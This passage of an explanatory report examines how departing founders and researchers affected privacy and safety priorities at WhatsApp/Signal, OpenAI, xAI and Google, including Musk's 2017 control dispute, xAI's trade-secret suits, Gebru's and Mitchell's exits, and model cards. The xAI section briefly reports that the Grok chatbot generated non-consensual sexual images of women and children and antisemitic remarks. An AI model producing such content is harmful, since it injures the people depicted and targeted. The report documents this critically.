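
Signal still carries no advertising. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, and her colleague Joshua Lund wrote in November 2023 that infrastructure cost about $14 million a year and some 50 staff another $19 million. They expected total costs to reach about $50 million a year by 2025. Acton's original contribution would cover one year at that rate, so Signal also needs donations.

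Signal has kept its purpose while paying these bills, but it has not faced the pressure that WhatsApp did. As a non-profit, it has no shareholders who could accept a $19 billion offer, and Acton's loan entitles him to repayment but not to a share of any profit. In effect, he used the legal structure to rule out the kind of sale he regretted. "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit," he told *Forbes*. It is unclear how Signal would fare if large donors lost interest.

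### What stayed at WhatsApp

Personal messages on WhatsApp are still end-to-end encrypted, eight years after Koum left. Meta ended the ban on advertising in June 2025, when it announced ads for the app's Updates tab, where people post temporary status messages and follow public channels. Meta said it would choose the ads using information such as a user's city, language and followed channels, but not the content of personal messages.

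One explanation is that a priority built into a product lasts longer than a promise about how to run it. To remove encryption, Meta would have to send new software to billions of phones, where security researchers could examine it and users could object. To share phone numbers, it only had to rewrite its terms, and to introduce advertising, it only had to add ads to a tab. Encryption also keeps working when nobody senior defends it, but someone has to defend a refusal to advertise whenever managers look for revenue.

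However, Facebook may have kept encryption because it was good for business. Rival apps offered it, and a company that can't read messages can't be made to hand over their content. Facebook offered the same protocol in Messenger while the founders were still at the company, and in December 2023 Meta began making encryption the default for personal chats in that app, which Acton and Koum had never run. This suggests the company would have valued encryption at WhatsApp without their influence.

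Banning advertising also cost Facebook more than encryption did, because a ban rules out the company's main source of income, while encryption still lets it sell advertisements based on everything except the messages. The ban outlasted its defenders' time at the company. Facebook planned to put advertising in WhatsApp, shelved the plan in early 2020, and introduced advertising seven years after Koum left. An informal promise can evidently survive for a while if breaking it is awkward or other sources of revenue are growing.

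A fair test would need a built-in feature that cost the company a lot to keep. The business version comes closest, because Acton thought revenue and encryption conflicted there. Facebook didn't change the encryption of personal chats and built a new service alongside them. The existing design seems to have limited what Facebook could easily do to private conversations, but it didn't stop the company from adding other services.

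Two lawsuits challenge parts of this account. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, that the company failed to deal with widespread account takeovers, and that it retaliated against him for raising the problems. Meta denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The second suit, in January 2026, alleged that Meta could read messages it claimed were encrypted. Meta called that allegation false.

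Only the second suit, if it succeeded, would show that the encryption itself had failed. Outsiders can examine the app's behaviour but not all of its code, so they have to take more on trust than they do with Signal, which publishes its code. If Baig is right, WhatsApp kept the encryption built into its software but neglected protections that depend on staff, budgets and managers who listen. He is a dismissed employee who wants damages, and Meta has just as strong an interest in denying his claims.

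### How often the staff of acquired companies leave

Takeovers also unsettle ordinary employees, who hold much of a company's know-how. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US census records to follow 230,000 employees of high-tech start-ups acquired in 3,700 takeovers between 1990 and 2011. He compared them with people the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the same year, matched on earnings, age and sex. In the first year after the takeover, 34% of the acquired staff left, compared with 12% of the regular hires, but the gap then narrowed.

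Kim's explanation is that acquired staff, unlike regular hires, did not choose to work for the buyer. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each firm was by the share of its former employees who went on to join start-ups. Acquired staff were much more likely to leave when their old firm scored higher than the buyer. The same mismatch made almost no difference among regular hires, presumably because they knew what they were joining.

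The best-paid quarter of acquired staff were especially likely to leave, but only after two years. Kim suggests they may have waited for shares to vest, as Koum partly did. His records do not separate resignations from dismissals. He tried to limit this problem by excluding anyone who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters, and found that the acquired staff who left were no more likely to become unemployed than other leavers.

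Kim's study provides a baseline for departures after a takeover. If a third of acquired staff leave within a year of an ordinary takeover, many departures are poor evidence of a dispute over principle. The study can't explain Acton's and Koum's decisions, though, because Kim left founders out of his main sample and WhatsApp was sold three years after the period he studied ended.

The published version of Kim's study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), found a smaller gap between acquired staff and regular hires when the start-up's founders stayed and when the buyer kept it as a separate unit. A promise of independence may therefore help the buyer keep know-how as well as reassure the founders. These are correlations, though, and a start-up whose founders want to stay may have found a better buyer. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim also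 found that takeovers substantially raised the rate at which acquired staff founded companies. He suggests that new owners give less priority to these employees' ideas, which is close to the economists' account of how disagreement produces spinoffs.

### How far the comparison with AI laboratories goes

AI researchers have made this comparison, including Zoë Hitzig, who likened OpenAI's advertising to Facebook's when she resigned in 2026. The comparison is strongest on money and control. WhatsApp's founders accepted Facebook's resources, relied partly on assurances about how it would behave, and found that they could not make it keep those assurances when it wanted more revenue. An AI company that depends on a large investor for computing power can end up in a similar position without being sold.

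The comparison is much weaker for safety technology. Encryption is a mature method with a precise goal, and outsiders can check a good deal of it. AI developers have nothing comparable that they can install once and leave in place. They have to test each new model, and they can change a model's behavior through further training, often without users noticing. Like the internal security that Baig says WhatsApp neglected, much of their safety work lasts only while the company employs people to do it and gives them authority.

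Hirschman's point about harms that people cannot escape by leaving also applies much less to WhatsApp than to AI accidents, because someone who distrusts Meta can switch to Signal if enough of their friends do too.

Finally, Acton could pay for his alternative himself, because Signal needed tens of millions of dollars a year and he had billions. But someone who leaves an AI laboratory to build leading models more carefully needs far more computing power than almost any individual can buy, so they have to turn to investors or a large technology company and bargain over control again.

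## Elon Musk's exit from OpenAI and the loss of xAI's co-founders

In 2017, OpenAI's founders realised that their research needed far more computing power than a non-profit could easily pay for, so they had to bargain over money and control. Elon Musk, its co-chair and main donor, wanted control of the for-profit company they were planning. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, and gave safety as a reason. By the end of March 2026, all eleven of his co-founders had reportedly left xAI.

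### The argument over control in 2017

The best evidence is the messages the founders sent each other at the time. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing it. The company chose which ones to include and blacked out some passages, but Musk confirmed the main terms when he testified in 2026.

At first the founders agreed on OpenAI's direction. In July 2017, the research chief Ilya Sutskever estimated that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. After a meeting that month, Greg Brockman, another founder, noted that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. Brockman and Sutskever thought so too.

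They disagreed about who would run the new company. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told Brockman in September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and proposed to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman would hold three seats between them. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control", though this would "change quickly".

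Musk expected the board to grow to 12 members or more, and on a board of 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. At the trial he said that his majority would have shrunk as the company took on investors. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given no assurance of this (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Altman testified that he thought Musk wanted long-term control (Quartz, 2026).

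In his email, Musk proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority. The other three directors could also have blocked newcomers, which would have stopped Musk from packing the board but would not have ended his control. He may have sincerely meant to give up control, but the terms left that decision to him.

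Control of the board also mattered for safety. In 2015, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. If the new company had kept that rule, Musk's appointees would have decided what was too dangerous to release.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want this, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive even though he said he hated the job.

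Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI. This is a limit on Hirschman's idea that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a threat to resign carries little weight when the company can finish the work without that person.

The email is more convincing than most accounts of a split because Sutskever and Brockman admitted in it that the prospect of a financial return within a few years had kept them from raising the problem earlier. They also said that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them either to continue with OpenAI as a non-profit or to start something on their own, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed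 to staying. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

### How Musk left

By January 2018, Musk believed that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two ways to catch up, which were a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work. He had already proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand independently. He also urged more work on safety and wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish.

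Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting in February. Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern the previous September, described the meeting to the jury, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk told the 50 or 60 people present that he had a conflict of interest because Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers. He also wanted to move faster than OpenAI. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam testified that when he told Musk racing to AGI was an "unsafe proposition", Musk became defensive and called him a jackass.

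Musk denied this. He testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live. At the next staff meeting, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

Achiam still works at OpenAI and owns shares in it worth more than $10 million, so he had a reason to help its case. But he and Musk differ mainly over the insult. In his January email, Musk called for "immediate and dramatic action" to catch up with Google and did not mention safety, which supports the more important part of Achiam's account.

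Musk was competing with OpenAI for staff before he left. He helped recruit one of its scientists, Andrej Karpathy, to Tesla, and told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he did not mind if Neuralink approached other OpenAI staff. He defended this at the trial by saying that people should be free to work where they like, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

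OpenAI kept its safety staff when Musk left but lost a donor who had given $38 million. A year later it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Musk's exit probably made OpenAI more dependent on commercial investors, but it can't be the only reason for that dependence, since the founders had agreed before he left that they needed a for-profit company.

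### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had breached it and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and award up to $134 billion to its non-profit arm.

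On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims after the three-year legal limit. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the others.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, acknowledged this, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the decision "technical" and said there were strong grounds for an appeal. But the judge said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that an appeal might be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

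The 2017 messages show that Musk was willing to lead a for-profit company, which makes it hard to present him as a consistent defender of non-profit AI. They do not clear OpenAI either. After the talks collapsed, Musk told the others to remain a non-profit if they wanted his money, and in January 2018 Brockman was still writing that they should try their best to remain one. Brockman also wrote in his journal about how to make a billion dollars for himself, and his stake is now worth about $30 billion. Both sides had reasons to describe a dispute over power and money as one about the good of humanity.

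### Safety at xAI

In an April 2023 interview, Musk said he would create "a third option" alongside Google and Microsoft, and that this "might be the best path to A.I. safety". He thought the big companies cared too much about profit and too little about safety, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Announces xAI* (2023). He unveiled xAI that July, with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. The company's stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe.

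But xAI was also a for-profit company. At the trial, Savitt asked Musk whether a profit motive made an AI company less safe. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too. He said he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. That distinction matters to donors, who gave money for a particular purpose, but it doesn't reduce the safety risk, because a company that seeks profit from its first day has the same reasons to cut corners as one that converts later.

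In 2025 xAI published a risk management framework, its version of the rules that leading developers write for testing and limiting dangerous capabilities. It mainly covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI systems. Publishing it committed xAI to part of the safety work Musk had called a priority, but the company still had to do that work. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. The term presumably refers to developers' reports on their models' safety tests. The admission is a poor sign in a chief executive who founded xAI partly out of concern for safety, though it is possible to run a careful company without knowing the name of every document.

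The image scandal around xAI's chatbot, Grok, is stronger evidence. CNN reported that for weeks Grok generated pornographic images of women and children without consent before xAI stopped it, and that it had also repeatedly produced antisemitic comments. Stopping the images was a much easier problem than preventing the danger from superhuman AI that Musk had warned about, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

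Two former employees described wider safety problems at xAI to The Verge, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship.

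Both sources were anonymous, and "zero" is probably an exaggeration, because xAI listed "safety tuning protocols" among its secrets in one of its lawsuits. But the image scandal supports their complaint that safeguards had a low priority. In his public reply about the departures, Musk said that xAI had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people, but he did not address the claims about safety. xAI did not respond when CNN asked about the departures.

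Musk may still have believed that he was pursuing safety. In 2017 and 2018 his main fear was that Google would reach AGI first, and someone with that fear can see speed as a safety measure. Safeguards that slow the company down or make its product less popular can then seem dangerous. A founder can therefore believe he is prioritizing safety while his company does less and less of what his colleagues would call safety work.

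### Who left xAI, and why

The eleven co-founders came mostly from the companies that xAI set out to challenge.

| Co-founder | Earlier employer or university | Departure from xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | 2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Said in January 2026 that he would step back |
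| Tony Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Google | By mid-March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | By mid-March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind, Google | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 |

Babuschkin has the clearest connection to safety. He left to start an investment firm that would support safety research and AI start-ups. He presented the firm as his next project, not as a protest against xAI, so his move shows that he cared about safety, but not that he thought xAI neglected it.

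Kosic went back to OpenAI. Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched a company called Epochal on 24 November 2026, which aims to teach AI systems to predict the future. Its first product lets AI agents search the web as it stood on a chosen past date, so that they can practise forecasting without seeing what happened next. *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zhang put in $100 million of his own money. Kommersant's *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего*, citing Bloomberg, reports that former employees of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have joined them.

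Yang stepped back after a diagnosis of Lyme disease. Arroyo (2026) reported in *xAI co-founders Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu join exodus from Musk's AI startup* that Wu and Ba thanked Musk in their farewell posts. Wu wrote that a small team with AI could "move mountains", and Ba wrote that he wanted to reconsider "the big picture". Musk did not name the people he had parted with, so outsiders cannot tell which co-founders, if any, he forced out.

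Ba's departure matters most for safety work because he had overseen it, along with research and the business for corporate customers, according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*. He reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. When one executive is responsible for safety, research and sales, pressure to improve research or sales can easily take time and staff from safety. By May, SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls was running xAI (Wayt, 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*).

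Seven of Musk's eleven co-founders left within two months of 2 February 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Klepper and Thompson would expect departures around a takeover, although this one was unusual because Musk controlled both companies. The deal also gave some staff the money to leave, and The Decoder reported that several were using it to start companies. The departures may have had nothing to do with safety.

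The co-founders had reason to be dissatisfied with the products as well. Former employees complained that xAI was stuck catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) argues that xAI's problems were organisational, since the company had plenty of money and one of the world's largest AI supercomputers. xAI lost Kroiss, who had led the first and largest stage of training, and Wu, who had led work on reasoning, but their teams may still have much of their know-how.

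### xAI's trade-secret lawsuits

Musk had defended people's right to work where they like, but xAI sued over what some of its engineers allegedly took with them. It sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. In September 2025 it also sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken Grok's source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI.

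xAI's revised complaint described the know-how in more detail (Tishler, 2025, *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*). xAI claimed Grok's code and design, the methods for training it and tuning it for safety, and the arrangement of the chips that run it. It also claimed its methods for cabling, powering and cooling data centres, its product plans and its suppliers' prices. xAI had to prove that these were trade secrets and that someone had misappropriated them.

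In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI but allowed xAI to try again. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal, or that former xAI engineers used stolen secrets in their new jobs at OpenAI. Lin wrote that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent", according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. She refused xAI's request for six months to investigate because it should have done that before suing.

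xAI's next attempt centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI had used the process to look for secrets about Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time permanently. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers even knew he might have done so, as The Next Web (2026) reported. She regarded questions about past projects, and about where a candidate would fit best, as routine. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her concern that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked about a candidate's past work.

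Lin's ruling offers some comfort to researchers who change jobs, since a new employer may ask what they worked on, and eight people leaving for the same rival at about the same time does not by itself prove a conspiracy. But Lin ruled only on OpenAI's conduct. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* notes that xAI is suing Li separately and that he denies wrongdoing. An engineer who reveals too much in an interview can still be sued even if the company that interviewed him is not.

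The case also ended before the court had to consider how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used a trade secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, and no one can tell from looking at them whose training methods produced them.

Because xAI claimed its safety-tuning methods as trade secrets, trade secret law could also restrict the spread of safety practices. If a court agreed that the unpublished methods were secret, someone who had helped develop them could not lawfully reproduce them at OpenAI or Anthropic without xAI's consent, even if they would make the new employer's models safer.

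## Google's Ethical AI team after its two leaders left

xAI went to court over methods it had never published. Five years earlier, Google and its own safety researchers had fought over whether the researchers could publish. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied how AI systems can harm the public, for example by working worse for some races than for others. In November 2020 an executive ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, or else to remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Gebru left in early December. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. It dismissed Mitchell the following February.

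The dispute was narrower than those at WhatsApp and OpenAI because neither woman was trying to run the company. But managers who decide what safety researchers can publish also control much of what outsiders can learn about the company's technology.

### The paper

Large language models learn to predict text from huge amounts of it, mostly from the web. By 2020 one of them, BERT, was helping to run Google's search engine. That September, 40 Google employees met to discuss the technology's future, including its ethics, but nobody invited the Ethical AI team, as Simonite reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). The same month, Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they and five co-authors began a survey of the models' known risks.

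*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) compares large language models to parrots that repeat words without knowing what they mean. It argues that training uses a great deal of energy, and that the people most hurt by climate change benefit least from the models. Developers collect too much text to check, so the models pick up racist and sexist language. Building ever-larger models also takes effort away from systems that might actually understand language. Readers may mistake fluent output for the words of someone accountable for them. The paper recommends weighing these harms before a project starts and building datasets only as large as developers can document.

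It contains no new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

### Two accounts of how Gebru left

The executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru that product leaders and others at Google had found the paper unacceptable. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send her. According to Gebru's notes, the objections included claims that the paper was too bleak and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

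Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. Kacholia rejected Gebru's offer the next day. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

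Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, gave the company's version in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both his email and Gebru's. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for review, but that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. He also complained that the paper ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. She said she had also told the public relations and policy staff about the project before starting it, and had heard nothing from them in two months except requests for updates.

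The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events. Gebru had set conditions for staying, which gives Google some basis for saying she "resigned". But she had proposed to leave later, and Google set an earlier date, citing her email as a reason. Her threat to leave did not give her the bargaining power that Hirschman described, because Google accepted her departure and met none of her conditions.

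Dean's criticism of the paper may have had some merit. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that he told staff in February it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He presumably meant an estimate, in both the draft and the published paper, that one way of training a language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Gebru defended the citation. Even if the figure was wrong, the usual remedy is a correction, and Gebru had asked how she could revise the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, as saying the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

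Google had also been tightening its control over other papers. Since June 2020, it had required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on "sensitive topics", which included bias in Google's own services. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation published in Insurance Journal, describes three papers that reviewers had softened. One was about systems that recommend content. A manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they removed every reference to Google products.

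Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the same review, so the pattern supports her account but doesn't prove it. Simonite lists other possible causes, including a turf war with teams closer to Google's products, and Gebru's earlier clashes with managers over race and sex discrimination. Any of these could explain why Google let other authors revise their papers but not Gebru.

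### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February. Its statement, quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), accused her of removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

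Both descriptions can be true, as with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. An employee who wants to prove mistreatment often needs documents she has no right to take, and the employer decides how severely to punish her for taking them.

Google could control whether its employees' names appeared on the paper, but not the paper itself, because Bender and a graduate student worked for a university. Bender, who had tenure, continued to present it. *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021) lists four authors, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", but Bender's slides credit seven people. The other three were members of Mitchell's team. Mitchell said through a lawyer that she had removed her name on Google's orders.

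### What Google changed

The remaining team members asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for an apology, Kacholia's reassignment and Gebru's return. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* reports that they wanted Gebru back at a higher level. Google instead appointed a vice president, Marian Croak, to run a new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise, which brought together ten teams. Bengio, whom both women had considered an ally, left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google. David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned in protest.

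Google's responsible AI work survived, judged by staff numbers and seniority. The company claimed to have hundreds of people working on it, promised to hire more, and now had a vice president in charge. But the Ethical AI team had been more independent than the other groups, which were closer to the company's business priorities. Merging the groups gave the work a more senior defender and also made it easier for one executive to set its agenda.

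Google also changed its review of papers. Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics rules were confusing and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify them. Teams began testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and executives said most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would require more input from lawyers and product teams. This would give more say over the papers to people whose products the researchers might criticise.

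In February 2021, Google researcher Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues about lawyers' edits to a paper showing that language models can reveal personal data from their training text. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had removed references to Google's technology. Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. That could justify removing a word like "breach", but it less clearly justifies replacing "concerns".

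The fate of Google's responsible-AI staff since then is much less clear. In 2023 the company merged Google Brain, the laboratory that had housed the Ethical AI team, with DeepMind. A reorganisation like that can change how many people count as working on responsible AI even if nobody's job changes. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a passage from its AI policy that had ruled out uses likely to cause harm. Dean left in 2026 to co-found a start-up. That year some Google DeepMind staff resigned, and others protested against contracts that barred them from criticising Google after they left. These events don't provide a headcount, but they show that researchers and managers were still arguing over what the researchers could tell the public.

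### Model cards

Before leaving Google, Gebru and Mitchell had published the idea of the model card, so its use needed no further permission from the company. A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies an AI model and explains what the model is for and how well it works. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018).

The card has nine sections. It opens with basic details, such as who built the model and when, followed by the uses the developers intend and those they advise against. The next sections list the factors that might affect performance (such as a person's skin type or the lighting in a photo), the measures of success, and the data developers used for testing and training. The last sections give the results, ethical considerations and warnings.

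The main innovation was to report results separately for different groups of people. Before then, developers compared models mainly by their performance on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). An overall score can hide differences between groups. Suppose a face detector is tested on 800 photos of people with lighter skin and 200 of people with darker skin. If it finds 792 faces in the first group and 158 in the second, its overall score is 95%, but a card would report 99% for the first group and 79% for the second. The card would also give results for combinations such as darker-skinned women, because a model can do fairly well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall but badly on darker-skinned women.

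Mitchell chose the name "model cards" because it sounded neutral, and she promoted the idea to other Google teams as a kind of product. Google's cloud computing division adopted it while she was still there. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) reported that by May 2021 some other organisations had also adopted the cards, and that an open-source tool for producing them was available. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) found that they were used especially at larger corporations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and listed card-writing tools from Hugging Face and the US Census Bureau.

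So adoption did not depend on the two women staying at Google. It may still have depended on them, because Mitchell joined Hugging Face, where she could promote the format to thousands of developers. Google also had other people who knew the idea well, since eight of the paper's nine authors worked there when they wrote it. The Census Bureau's tool is better evidence that the format could spread without its inventors.

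Model cards also spread because they require little of a company. The proposal lets developers adapt the sections and withhold proprietary training techniques, and it allows for developers who can't describe their training data. A company can publish a poor result and release the model anyway. Publishing a card may even help attract users, as *What's documented in AI?* found a moderate effect on downloads. This fits the earlier expectation that competitors will copy safeguards customers notice before they copy those that delay a release.

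The model card format is also out of date. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that its original guidance predates general-purpose AI models and has no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments. A developer can therefore publish a model card that covers none of the dangers people now worry about most.

### Working without access to Google's products

Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, and Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker later left Google to join it. She told Time in *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022) that she wanted people harmed by technology to "imagine the future that they want". At DAIR she no longer needed a company's approval to publish. In 2024 the institute and two German partners released a report on the exploitation of people who label data and moderate social media for technology companies.

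A survey like "Stochastic Parrots" needs only published research, so Gebru could have written it at DAIR. Testing large models is harder because, as Simonite notes, few institutions outside the big companies have enough data and computing power. At Hugging Face, Mitchell could study openly released models, but she had no more access to Google's unreleased models than any other outsider.

Access had mattered most when the Ethical AI team wanted to change a product. The team noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests answers to emails, assumed that an engineer was a "he". One member's quiet chat with an engineer on the project helped start the discussions that led Google to remove gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for approved media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs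 for almost any purpose. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for safeguards herself because product teams had no engineers to spare.

Outsiders can also change products. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, showed that face-analysis services from IBM, Microsoft and others were far less accurate for Black women than for white men. IBM and Microsoft issued contrite statements. But the services were already on sale when the researchers tested them.

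Gebru and Mitchell had little influence over Google's large language models even before they left. Google had excluded their team from the September 2020 meeting, and in May 2021 it announced that the models would play a more central role in its search engine and voice assistant. They might not have changed that plan by staying. After they left, developers they had never met continued to fill in model cards, but Gebru and Mitchell could no longer ask a Google engineer to fix a feature before its launch.

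## The 2020–21 departures from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

In December 2020, the month that Gebru left Google, Dario Amodei told an online staff meeting that he and six colleagues were leaving OpenAI. Amodei was vice president of research and had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In 2021 the group founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had become OpenAI's closest rival by 2026. Acton had taken his priorities to a non-profit and Gebru took hers to a research institute, but Amodei's group set out to build the same technology as their old employer, in a company that depends on investors and customers. That makes Anthropic the best test so far of whether a spinoff keeps safety a priority.

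### Who left

When OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on 29 December, it named only Amodei and mentioned "a handful" of colleagues. Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* counts eleven people, including his sister Daniela. The totals probably differ because staff kept resigning for some weeks after the meeting. These are some of the people who went to Anthropic:

| Person | Main work at OpenAI |
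|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |
| Jared Kaplan | How models improve with size (also a physics professor) |
| Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan | How models improve with size |
| Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann | Building and training GPT-3 |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |
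| Amanda Askell | Policy research and the evaluation of GPT-3 |

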